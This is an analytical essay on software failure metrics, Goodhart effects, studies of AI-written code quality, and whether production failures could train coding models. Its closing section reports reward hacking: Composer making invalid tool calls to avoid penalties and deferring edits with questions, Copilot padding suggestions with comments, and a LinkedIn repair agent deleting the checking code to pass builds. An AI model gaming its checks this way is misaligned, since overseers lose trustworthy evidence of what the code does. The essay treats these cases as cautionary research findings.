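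The categories overlap, and *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional version is not really what Goodhart's law was about. Both objections are reasonable, but the distinctions still help in choosing a remedy. More data will reduce the effects of luck, for example, but won't stop a team from padding its deployments. Manheim and Garrabrant expect Goodhart effects to grow with the effort put into optimizing a measure, which would matter if companies trained coding models on these records.

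It matters more to customers whether a tactic is merely useless or does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law "weak" when pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, and "strong" when it is harmful. Padding is a weak case because it leaves customers where they were, while leaving a faulty version live is a strong one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that long tails, meaning frequent extreme values, favor the strong version. Change failure rate counts every failure as one, whether it affects three customers or three million, so its gap from real harm probably has a long tail. Applying their mathematical result to software teams is an analogy, but it gives a reason to worry more about the rare hidden disaster than about many small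 relabelled faults.

### Pairing speed with stability

The most common remedy is to combine measures so that pushing one too far worsens another. Harvey recommends metrics with "a healthy amount of tension between them", and DX's *How to Misuse & Abuse DORA Metrics* summarizes the engineer Bryan Finster's warning that measuring deployment frequency without quality measures leads to poor outcomes. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory partly supports this approach. A worker who bears the cost of wear on a machine may use it too cautiously, and a stronger reward for output can correct that. A team judged only on failures may likewise be too cautious about releasing changes, and rewarding its output as well can help.

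The June team's options show the limits of pairing:

| What the team does | Change failure rate | Rework rate | Deployments | Harm to users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10% | 3% | 200 | As before |
| Adds trivial deployments | 5% | 1.5% | 400 | As before |
| Relabels five failures | 7.5% | 3% | 200 | As before, unless faults recur |
| Folds repairs into planned releases | 7.2% | 0% | 194 | Higher if the wait is long |
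| Uses flags and counts only the deployment log | 4% | 3% | 200 | Often lower |
| Splits risky changes | 5.6% | 1.7% | 360 | As before or lower |
| Leaves four faulty versions live | 8% | 3% | 200 | Higher |
| Avoids risky but needed work | 6.7% | 3.3% | 180 | Lower now, perhaps higher later |

(The rework rates assume that the five relabelled failures were not hotfixes and that the team still makes six hotfixes unless it folds them into planned releases.)

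Pairing speed and stability metrics discourages teams from accepting more failures to deploy faster, or from deploying less to appear stable. It does not prevent moves that improve both scores. Padding the count with trivial deployments improves all three numbers, so a company that rewards both speed and stability rewards padding twice. Deployment frequency gives a useful warning only about avoided work, and even then a fall from 200 to 180 deployments could just as easily be due to a public holiday.

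Rework rate does only a little better than change failure rate. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) values it for catching defects that reach users without causing an immediate deployment failure. It would rise if the team left a faulty version live and later rushed out a repair, but if the repair waits for a planned release, the fault can stay out of both rates.

Pairing the change failure rate with a measure of what customers experience works better. Nash recommends service level objectives, targets for how well a service works for its users, along with other customer feedback. The shop could track the share of payments that fail. Padding and relabelling would leave that share unchanged, and a faulty version left live would raise it. But an overall figure like this misses rare faults, as the shop's canary check did, and a problem at a bank could raise it when the team has done nothing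 wrong.

### Measuring services against their own past

Harvey also advises teams to apply the metrics to one application or service at a time and not to compete with each other. Scoring individuals would be worse than scoring teams, because it gives everyone a reason to avoid difficult work. A developer who ships ten changes in a month and breaks something once has a 10% failure rate, and a developer who volunteers for the payments library will look worse than a colleague who edits help pages.

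Measuring change failure rate by service rather than by team reduces the pressure on teams to lower it, but each rate is then based on fewer deployments. On a service with 20 deployments a month, one failure adds five percentage points, so relabelling a single fault can make a bad month look good. If a service has only one team, people will still know that its rate is that team's score.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest a more radical change: redesigning jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. The first worker can then have strong incentives without neglecting anything. In software, one group might ship routine changes for a bonus while another replaces old libraries on a fixed salary. This split conflicts with Harvey's advice that development, operations and release teams should share all five metrics. Harvey argues that giving teams different metrics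 leads to friction and finger-pointing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model leaves out much of what worries Harvey, since a group that ships quickly can leave the other to deal with the consequences.

Comparing a service only with its own past deals with differences between products. It also makes it worthwhile to collect data for longer. With a year of data in each period instead of a month, the June team's real improvement from 10% to 7.5% would almost certainly show. Kaplan-Moss advises teams to measure for several quarters before setting a target, or not to set one at all. But the comparison is only useful if the team keeps counting failures the same way. When the June team starts calling some failures known issues, it looks better than it did in the past because it is counting fewer of its failures.

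### Auditing labels and encouraging reports

To check for that kind of drift, someone from outside the team can audit a sample of deployments, using a written definition to decide which failed. After the team has relabelled five failures, its records show 185 successful deployments, five of which actually failed. An auditor who picks 20 of the 185 at random has about a 44% chance of finding at least one of the five. Starting with deployments linked to customer complaints, rollbacks or flag changes would be more efficient, but it would miss faults that didn't show up in any of those records.

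An audit also needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way, even when the data comes from automatic logs. DORA's 2025 report calls it a common misconception that metrics from logs are objective, since tools collect data in different ways and people still have to interpret the results.

Blameless reporting removes the reasons to hide a failure. Software Engineering Daily's *More, more, more! Why the most resilient companies want more incidents* recommends making minor incidents very easy to file and accepting some false positives, because fear of what will happen next keeps people from reporting. Nash (2022), in *Tales from the VOID*, argues that even searching for a single root cause can make people less willing to admit mistakes. Nash also recommends that companies study near misses, since engineers can discuss them without the pressure that follows a real outage.

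Blame-free reporting is hard to combine with a target for the failure rate. Suppose a team makes 200 changes a month and records 20 failures, a rate of 10%. If its engineers begin reporting ten faults a month that they used to fix quietly, the rate rises to 15%, although the software is no worse. A manager who promises not to blame anyone and then asks why the rate has gone up will soon get fewer reports. The company can keep separate records for learning and for evaluation, but engineers may reasonably doubt that the two will stay separate.

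Some companies therefore make the number a target for a team other than the one whose work it measures. Abi Noda, in conversation with Beck, describes engineering measures that serve as a target for the internal team that builds developers' tools, while the developers themselves hardly think about them. Noda says that Google presents measurement as a way to remove friction from developers' work. The tools team could still improve the number without making changes safer. But it usually doesn't decide whether another team's bad deployment was a failure or a known issue, which makes the simplest manipulation harder.

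## What failure metrics show about AI-written changes

AI coding tools let a team make many more changes and may alter how likely each change is to fail. Failure metrics tend to mix these two effects. The best studies are designed to separate them, and their results are less alarming than the headline figures.

### DORA's survey

In 2024, DORA found that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability (more failed deployments and unplanned repairs). In 2025, heavier AI use was still associated with higher instability, but also with higher throughput. DORA suggests that throughput recovered because people had learned where AI helps, companies had adapted and the tools had improved. It acknowledges that its survey can't explain why instability didn't improve too.

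Readers can't compare the sizes of the two years' estimates because DORA changed the scale. The 2025 estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. DORA charts them without printing the values and gives each an 89% credible interval, a range with an 89% chance of containing the true value if the model is right. The chart's axis ends at 0.20, so the association with instability is modest. Even at 0.20, a respondent whose AI adoption is one standard deviation above average would typically be at about the 58th percentile for instability, instead of the 50th.

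DORA measured AI adoption by asking how much people had relied on AI in the previous three months, how much they had trusted its output, and how often they had turned to it to solve a problem. A heavy user who distrusts AI therefore scores lower than an equally heavy user who trusts it. Some of the extra instability could come from trusting the output too much rather than from using AI.

The estimates compare people with similar traits, workplaces and processes, as far as the questionnaire could measure them. DORA now calls these results "comparisons" instead of "effects". That caution is justified because a team with a fragile product might use AI heavily to keep up with repairs, in which case the instability came first. Respondents also reported their own use of AI, but the failure rate they reported was for a service that many colleagues work on.

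On the other hand, enthusiasm for AI doesn't easily explain why heavy users reported more failed deployments. Enthusiastic users might exaggerate how well everything is going, and heavy users did report better code, better products and more effective work. But the same enthusiasm should have made them report fewer failed deployments.

DORA found no sign that AI adoption weakened the link between unstable delivery and its usual harms. Unstable delivery still went with worse product performance and more burnout. DORA was testing the argument, made by some people, that instability matters less when a team can repair faults very quickly.

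### Faros and the tripled incident rate

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) relies on telemetry instead of a survey, and its figures are much more dramatic. The company sells software for managing AI coding tools, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. It analyzed two years of data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams, and compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use:

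| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
| --- | --- |
| Incidents per merged change | +242.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per merged change | +28.7% |
| Merged changes per developer | +16.2% |
| Deployments per week (about a tenth of the data) | about −11% |

These numbers come from the systems of Faros's customers, so the 242.7% is Faros's figure, not DORA's. DORA's survey covers failed deployments and does not measure incidents per merged change.

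The 242.7% increase in incidents per merged change is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. If monthly incidents rose to 1.579 times their old level and incidents per merged change rose to 3.427 times theirs, merged changes must have fallen to 46% of their old level (1.579 ÷ 3.427). But each developer merged 16.2% more changes, so the figures can all be true of the same teams only if those teams lost about 60% of their developers.

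More likely, the figures describe different teams. Faros reported a measure if at least six companies had data for it and its correlation with AI use was statistically significant, so each row may cover a different group. The results could also depend on how Faros combined each team's percentage change into one number, which its method section doesn't explain. If one team goes from 1 incident to 6 (+500%) and another goes from 50 to 45 (-10%), the average change is +245%, although the total stays at 51.

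Faros writes that the probability of an incident has more than tripled for every merged change. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* corrects this in the text, though not in the heading above it. It explains that the figure is a ratio, not a probability, because one change can cause several incidents and many incidents are unrelated to the latest merge.

The comparison is also close to a simple before-and-after, because AI use rose over the two years and a team's quarters of highest use will mostly be its latest ones. If companies also installed better monitoring or began recording smaller incidents in that time, the resulting increase in recorded incidents would look like an effect of AI. Faros left out measures without a significant correlation, so readers can't see which aspects of quality stayed the same.

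Faros uses its data to dispute DORA's view that good engineering practices protect teams from AI's drawbacks. It says that strong and weak teams deteriorated alike, but none of its seven findings gives separate figures for the two groups. Faros also says that surveys miss this deterioration because developers feel productive long before the incidents reach them. That is plausible, but DORA's respondents did report more instability.

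The survey and the telemetry both point to more failures. Because they have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. I would put little weight on the size of the increase Faros reports, though.

Build records are more encouraging. CircleCI's build success rates had recovered by August 2026, although teams were presumably using no less AI by then. This recovery is a reason to doubt that quality must keep falling as AI use grows.

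### When the number of changes doubles

A team's failures can rise or fall depending on what it divides them by. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a month and ships them in 200 deployments, of which 20 fail. It then adopts AI tools and makes 2,000 changes a month, and 30 deployments fail. The table shows two versions of what happens next, one in which the team keeps its release schedule and one in which it releases more often:

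| | Before AI | After, same schedule | After, more releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Deployments | 200 | 200 | 500 |
| Failed deployments | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Failures per change | 2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Failures per deployment | 10% | 15% | 6% |

In both versions, the average change has become safer, but customers experience 50% more failures. DORA's change failure rate rises in one version and falls in the other only because their release schedules differ.

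The number of failures is the best guide to what customers experience, while failures per change better reflects code quality. But the rate per change can still mislead if changes get larger, because larger changes have more room for mistakes. Failures per change could rise while failures per line stay the same. In Faros's data, the average change was 51.3% larger when teams used AI heavily. Faros says it has not yet examined whether the increase in bugs and incidents persists after adjusting for size.

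*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged changes within a year. The firm reached the target in April 2026, by which time about 90% of its changes carried an AI label. The paper estimates that, at that month's level of AI use, a developer made 1.8 times as many changes as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. Reverts therefore fell by about 22% as a share of changes (1.4 ÷ 1.8 = 0.78), even though each developer made more of them.

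The study's revert figures record whether a change is itself a revert, not whether someone later reverted it. AI-labelled changes were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts after the target was announced, but this may only mean that developers don't need AI to undo a commit. The company-wide fall in the share of changes that are reverts is more useful, because it covers every revert regardless of who wrote the original change.

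### A placebo for bug fixes

Bug fixes grew faster than other work at this firm. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers made 2.6 times as many fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many changes overall. They may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced.

He and colleagues checked whether the author of each merged change opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. They compared AI-labelled changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. A fix followed 45.5% of changes overall, and followed AI-labelled changes 5.3 percentage points more often.

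This result could mean that AI-written code has more bugs, or that people who use AI are busier and open more changes of every kind. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers also measured new features as a placebo outcome, something that faulty code should not affect. If AI-labelled changes led to more fixes because they contained more bugs, fixes should increase clearly more than features.

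New features followed AI-labelled changes 4.8 points more often. The estimated difference between the two increases was 0.3 points, with a p-value of 0.78, so if there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 78% of the time. Simple subtraction gives 0.5 points, so the researchers presumably estimated the difference separately. Over 14 days the difference was 0.6 points, also well within the range of chance.

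This check explains away most of the apparent problem, but it can't rule out a small one. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly two percentage points either way, so AI-labelled changes could still lead to about two extra fixes per hundred. The check also misses fixes by anyone other than the original author, and some "features" may complete work that the AI left unfinished. He and colleagues call the result suggestive because they could not see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

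### Following agents' changes for 30 days

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied changes that five AI coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot, contributed to popular open-source projects between December 2024 and July 2025. For each merged change, they looked for a later one that merged within 30 days, was labelled as a fix, and edited at least one of the same files. They ignored files that almost every change edits.

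This file search found a possible fix for 22.9% of the agents' changes. Two people then judged a sample of the pairs, and a language model judged the rest, to decide whether the later change repaired something the earlier one had introduced. Only 4.5% of the agents' changes had a verified fix, so about four in five of those that the search alone would have marked as faulty had none. Labeling changes automatically with such a search may therefore be unreliable. When a person rechecked 60 pairs that the model had classified as fixes, 54 were correct, with the same accuracy for agents' and humans' changes.

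Agents' changes still needed repairs more often than people's. Over the same period, 3.68% of agents' changes had a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. The 95% confidence interval was 1.10 to 2.39, so agents' odds could be only slightly higher or more than double.

The result is consistent with the placebo study. The gap between 3.68% and 2.34% is about 1.3 points over 30 days, and roughly half of the fixes arrived in the first week. That suggests a gap of about 0.7 points within seven days, which is too small for He and colleagues to detect with a two-point margin of error.

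There are several reasons not to read 1.62 as a measure of how much worse agents code. The comparison adjusts for the repository but not for the task, and maintainers may give agents different work from what they do themselves. Fixes may also be more common when they take little effort. The agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' changes, so maintainers may be asking agents to fix small blemishes that someone working by hand would leave. The agents are now well over a year old, which is a long time for coding models.

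### RADAR: failure records as permission

Meta uses failure records to decide which changes can go live without a human reading them. It built its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), in response to the volume of AI-written code. Adams and colleagues report that changes per developer rose 51% in a year, that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth, and that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was shrinking.

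Many of the agents' changes come from a tool called RACER, which works from runbooks. A runbook is a prepared set of instructions for one type of task, such as deleting unused code or moving to a new software framework. RADAR judges each runbook by its own history. To qualify, a runbook needs:

- no production incidents in the past 60 days
- a low rate of reverts over the same period
- a low rate of rejection by human reviewers
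- a minimum number of merged changes, so that the record means something

Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive code. It also limits how many changes a runbook can merge in a day. The limit ranges from 10 for a cautious start to 2,000 for a runbook with a long safe record.

A good history gets a runbook's changes into the queue, but each change must still pass fixed rules, such as a ban on code that falls under financial reporting law. Its risk score must then place it among the safest 50% of changes if its runbook has a strong record, or the safest 20% otherwise. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the code and sorts every edit into categories. It approves the change only if all the edits are of a safe kind, such as formatting or added tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. Approved changes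 wait for a set time before they merge, so that a human can still object.

The 60-day record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because incidents are rare. A runbook whose changes each had the average 0.2% chance of causing an incident would have an 82% chance of getting through 100 changes without one (0.998¹⁰⁰). Even at five times the average risk, the chance would be 37%. A clean record after 3,000 changes would be very convincing, since a runbook with average risk would have almost no chance of achieving it. Adams and colleagues don't give the minimum number of changes that Meta requires.

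Reverts and rejections are therefore the main evidence for judging less active runbooks. But once a runbook qualifies, people stop reviewing the changes that RADAR approves and see mainly the ones it turns down. The rejection rate then reflects the runbook's most doubtful changes and gives little information about those that merge without review. The main warnings about the unreviewed changes are reverts and incidents, which come only after the code has merged.

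### Why RADAR's changes fail less often

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the study. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. These differences are too large to be due to chance.

These figures do not compare AI with human programmers, because RADAR also handles changes that people wrote and mechanical edits from scripts that involve no AI. Those edits can skip the risk score and the AI reviewer once someone has approved the script.

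The figures also don't show that automated review is safer than human review, because RADAR picks changes that were already unlikely to fail. In Meta's test of its risk score on changes from 2023, the half it rated safer caused 35 of the 305 incidents, about one eighth as many as the riskier half, even though people reviewed both halves the same way. RADAR then removes changes from runbooks with bad records and changes to sensitive code, and its AI reviewer favors edits that don't alter what the software does. These filters could plausibly account for the rest of the gap.

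The choice of denominator may also make RADAR's results look better than they are. Adams and colleagues divide by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not merge. Some of those presumably merged after a person approved them, but any that never merged could not have caused an incident or needed a revert. If none of that 38% merged, the true ratios for merged changes would be about one half for reverts and one thirty-first for incidents. Even in this extreme case, the incident rate would be very low.

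During the rollout, Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say that safety did not suffer, but they give only one revert ratio and one incident ratio for the whole period, so readers can't check this by comparing results before and after the threshold was relaxed.

The strongest evidence that little was lost by skipping human review comes from a footnote about experts who examined all the incidents. They apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the wording is rather unclear. This conclusion is more persuasive because people who already know about a fault tend to think it was easy to spot. However, the experts were judging what reviewers would have done, and their judgment was not tested.

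### Could less attention mean fewer reverts?

To revert a change, someone has to notice a problem, suspect the right change and decide to undo it. People who write or review a change know what it was supposed to do and may watch it after release. When an agent writes a change and another program approves it, there may be nobody who remembers it.

This alone could produce RADAR's lower revert rate. Suppose 1% of changes are faulty, whether or not people review them. If engineers notice and revert 60% of the faulty changes that people reviewed but only 20% of those that nobody read, the revert rate will be 0.6% for reviewed changes and one third of that, 0.2%, for unreviewed ones, even though the same share of both groups is faulty.

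The opposite effect is also possible. Engineers may revert an agent's change more readily than a colleague's because no author will object and the agent can try again. Adams and colleagues note that some reverts are precautionary and that engineers may fix a regression without ever declaring an incident, but they don't estimate how often either happens.

Inattention is much less likely to explain the incident rate. Customers and monitoring systems detect a serious outage regardless of who reviewed the code, and Meta investigates the cause of every incident. An investigator might overlook a dull cleanup change as the cause, but probably not in 49 out of 50 cases.

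A revert may mean little for this kind of change. RADAR's changes had one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes but one third the revert rate, so they had about 17 times as many reverts per incident. Most of those reverts must have been for minor faults, precautions or changes that somebody didn't want. A rule that suspends a runbook for too many reverts therefore partly measures how much engineers like the runbook's changes.

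At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of reverts fell slightly over this period, which could mean that the code held up well or that fewer people knew the code well enough to object to it.

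Evidence from open source is inconclusive. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' changes within the same repository and found that those with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix. Difficult changes may simply attract more reviewers, as they do at Meta. Reviewers who know a change well may also be better at finding its faults later.

Meta could separate these explanations by sending a random sample of RADAR-approved changes to human reviewers and comparing them with the rest. Incidents would be too rare to use as the main measure. If ordinary changes still cause incidents at the 2023 rate of about 0.17%, one fiftieth of that rate would mean roughly 18 incidents in 535,290 changes. Meta would then need about 700,000 changes in each group to reliably detect a doubling of that rate. It would be more practical to have engineers look for faults in a few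 thousand merged changes from both groups, without telling them which ones a person had already reviewed.

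## Should production failures be used as reward for coding models?

Meta uses reverts and incidents to decide which automated changes can merge without a human reader. A company could go further and train a coding model on the same records, giving a lower reward to changes that failed in live use. The argument for doing this has five premises:

1. Failures in live use measure something users care about that tests miss.
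2. Engineers can assign a failure to the change that caused it.
3. Failures are frequent and prompt enough to learn from.
4. The signal stays informative once training pushes a model to improve it.
5. The signal adds something to tests and human review.

As of early December 2026, no published system appears to use reverts, incidents or failure rates as reward for a coding model, though some companies may do so privately. Other companies have described the results of training on related signals, mainly merged code and users' reactions, and those results are relevant to most of the premises.

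### What companies train on now

Meta's SWE-RL, from early 2025, was an early attempt to train a model on the history of real software. Researchers collected merged pull requests, showed the model the problem report and the surrounding code, and rewarded it for writing an edit similar to the merged one. This method needs no tests, but it gives a low reward to an equally good fix that looks different, and full reward for reproducing a merged edit that later caused an outage.

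The closest published use of reverts is to filter training data. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained reward models, which score code so that another model can learn from the scores. They took many of their examples from GitHub commits, keeping only those from merged pull requests that nobody had reverted. A revert therefore removes an example from the data but isn't used as a penalty.

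Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published the most about training on live users. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, so the model had mainly learned to hold back suggestions that users wouldn't have accepted.

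Cursor applies a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains that the company turns users' responses into reward and can release a new version every five hours. Compared with the earlier version, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. This supplements training in simulated sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the reward in those sessions, which covers correctness and brevity, with additional rewards for qualities such as coding style and penalties for leaving to-do items unfinished.

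Other companies have used similar signals. Dong (2024), in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, reported that training on how programmers act in their editors helped Augment Code's model as much as doubling its size would have. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* offers an open-source system for training on accepted and rejected suggestions.

These user signals come from the person who asked for the code, usually within minutes or hours, and none depends on what happened after deployment.

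### Do failures reveal what tests miss?

The tests missed the online shop's gift-card fault because nobody had thought to check what happens when the second payment fails. Every test suite has such gaps, and high scores on public benchmarks don't show that a model avoids faults that tests miss. Cursor finds that these scores often correlate only loosely with how useful a model is in real work. The tasks in Cursor's own benchmark come from its engineers' sessions and require a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two popular benchmarks.

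Simulated tasks have another weakness. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment. If it behaves differently there, its test scores will poorly predict its behavior in real use.

The best evidence for the first premise comes from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained critics, which are models that read the record of an agent's work and predict whether it succeeded. They tested the critics on real users' work. Given one success and one failure, a critic trained only on benchmark tasks ranked the success higher 45–48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The best critic trained on real outcomes did so 69% of the time.

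However, "success" in this study meant that a pull request was merged or that the agent's code was still there at the merge. Both happen before the code reaches customers. The study shows that tests miss things programmers care about, but it doesn't show that production failures would measure those things.

Failures also cover only a small part of what customers want. A feature that nobody needs may never cause an incident, and a confusing page may annoy people for years without anyone rolling it back. This matters little if the company also uses other rewards, because failures then need to cover only the harm that those rewards miss. The first premise is sound for damage that somebody notices and records.

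### Does the blame reach the right change?

Mistaken labels weaken the training signal but don't reverse it if the mistakes are random. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that developers revert 60% of harmful changes and 1% of harmless ones. If a new model halves the share of harmful changes from 2% to 1%, its revert rate falls from 2.18% to 1.59%. With perfect labels, a company would need about 2,300 changes from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With reverts as labels, it would need about 8,300, which a company with plenty of changes could accept.

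Errors in tracing failures to code changes aren't random. Google's automatic search, for example, too often identifies changes to core libraries as the cause. A model trained on those labels would learn that core libraries are risky to change, however well it edits them.

It can also be unclear who wrote the faulty lines. Adams and colleagues report that 59% of the changes from Meta's RACER tool landed without human revisions, so people were involved in the other 41%. Wang and colleagues point out that several conversations with an agent can contribute to one pull request, and that users may undo the agent's edits or add their own before the merge. They therefore traced each commit to the conversation that produced it and left doubtful cases unlabelled. Only 4% of their 151,837 pieces of work received a label for surviving code.

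Measurements of code survival can depend on how researchers track code after a merge. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares the methods of earlier studies. One looked for each line's content in the next commit, another followed the most-changed file in a pull request, and another looked for later pull requests that edited the same file. A company would have to choose such a rule before using survival as a reward, and its model would then learn to do well under that rule.

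AI tools have also begun to help record failures. *Bots for the last mile* (Lalkaka, September 2026) introduced a Cursor bot that monitors a change after deployment, flags the suspected change when something gets worse, and can prepare a revert for a person to approve. This could make failure records faster to produce and more complete. But a model trained on the resulting reverts would learn partly to write changes that the bot doesn't flag, especially if people approve the bot's reverts without much thought.

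The second premise therefore holds best at companies like Meta, which investigate every incident. At a company that has only raw reverts, I would use the labels to compare models but not to train them, because they are too biased for training.

### How many changes would it take?

Serious failures are rare, which makes them expensive to learn from. To compare failure rates p₁ and p₂ with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, a company needs roughly this many changes from each model:

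n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

A rate of 0.2% is close to Meta's share of changes that caused a SEV, while 12% lies in the middle of DORA's median band:

| Failure rate of old and new model | Changes needed from each | Expected failures, old and new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 | 47 and 24 |
| 12% and 6% | 350 | 42 and 21 |
| 0.2% and 0.18% | 740,000 | 1,480 and 1,330 |
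| 12% and 10.8% | 11,000 | 1,320 and 1,190 |

Detecting a halving of the failure rate takes about 65 to 70 failures in total whether failures are common or rare, but the company must ship more changes to collect them when failures are rare. RACER landed about 3,000 changes a week at the time of Meta's study, so it would need almost 16 weeks to supply both groups in the first row. Cutting a failure rate by a tenth would be a respectable result for one round of training, but as the last two rows show, detecting it takes about 30 times as many changes as detecting a halving.

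Training doesn't need statistical proof at every step, because it adds up many small, noisy adjustments and most of the noise eventually cancels out. But it still needs failures to learn from. A batch of 1,000 changes with a 0.2% failure rate contains two failures on average, and about one batch in seven contains none.

Live use also rules out comparing several attempts at the same task, which makes test-based training efficient. In simulation, Composer attempts each task several times, and training favors the attempts that scored best. A live service normally receives only one version of a change, so if it fails, nobody knows whether another version would have worked or the task was simply hard.

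More frequent signals would help. Reverts are more common than incidents, and merge decisions are common and fast. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that maintainers reached a decision on half of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex in under an hour, and on half of those from GitHub's Copilot within 13 hours. But a merge decision is a reviewer's judgment, made before there is any evidence of how the code performs in production.

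### When the model has moved on

Delay is another problem. If a company waits 14 days before counting a change as harmless and releases a new version of its model every five hours, the result will arrive 67 versions later, or 144 versions later with a 30-day wait.

The standard training method assumes that the model being trained wrote the code being scored. If an older model wrote it, trainers can correct for the mismatch by giving more weight to changes that the new model is more likely to write than the old one was. But this weight is a product of ratios, one for each token. If the new model is 0.1% more likely to choose each token in a change of 10,000 tokens, the weight is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000. In practice, some tokens become more likely and others less likely, which partly cancels out, but a few old changes can still outweigh the rest. Trainers usually cap the weights, which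 makes training more stable but introduces some bias.

Jackson and colleagues describe their live reward as noisy even with fresh data, and say that progress takes large batches. Their users normally respond within an hour.

Rerunning old tasks on the new model is difficult because the old code may no longer build. Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, tried to reproduce past repairs at LinkedIn and found that 40% no longer built, partly because their dependencies had changed. They recovered about a fifth of the failed repairs by pinning dependency versions.

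A company could instead keep one model in use for a month, or use a year of outcomes to choose training examples for the next model. Wang and colleagues tried something close to the second option. They fine-tuned a model on examples in which all of the agent's code had survived to the merge. The model then solved 50.4% of a 500-task benchmark, up from 46.6% before the training. Some of that 19-task gain could be luck.

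Learning from production failures also raises an ethical problem that simulated training doesn't, because each failure affects real customers. Companies can fairly use failures that would have happened anyway, but they shouldn't let a model experiment with a payment system to collect more.

The third premise is therefore false for incidents at nearly every company. It is more plausible for reverts and failed deployments if the company trains in occasional large batches.

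### What a model could learn instead

A coding model has no bonus or career to protect. The company can also deny it access to the incident tracker, which prevents it from relabeling failures as known issues, one of the June team's easiest options. But most of the other tactics don't depend on a motive, because training strengthens whatever behavior came before a higher reward, including behavior nobody intended to reward.

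Cursor's coding model, Composer, is one of many published examples of models exploiting flaws in their reward. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, which is a badly formed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. They say the share of responses with edits would otherwise have fallen steeply.

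GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a heavy focus on acceptance rates could favor many short, simple suggestions from Copilot. An early version of Copilot's later training made suggestions too long by filling the code with comments. GitHub added limits on comments and began to track how many accepted characters users kept.

The reward in the LinkedIn case is the closest to a failure metric. Zhu and colleagues rewarded an agent when the software built successfully after its repair. After 1,000 training steps, its success rate on new problems rose from 17% to 24%. Extending the training to 3,000 steps raised it to 65%, but the agent did this by removing the code that did the checking. To save time, the researchers had switched off an AI judge in this version and relied on occasional checks by people.

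Models can exploit test-based rewards too. Cursor found that Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, did so in unexpected ways as it became more capable. Any comparison between production failures and tests therefore has to account for the flaws in tests.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live rewards make cheating easier to correct. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, and each complaint helps the company repair the reward. This argument is good when users notice the problem within an hour, but much weaker for faults that surface after the company has stopped waiting for failures. A model penalized only for failures in the first 14 days would have no reason to avoid code that fails on day 40, and might come to favor such code if it is easier to write.

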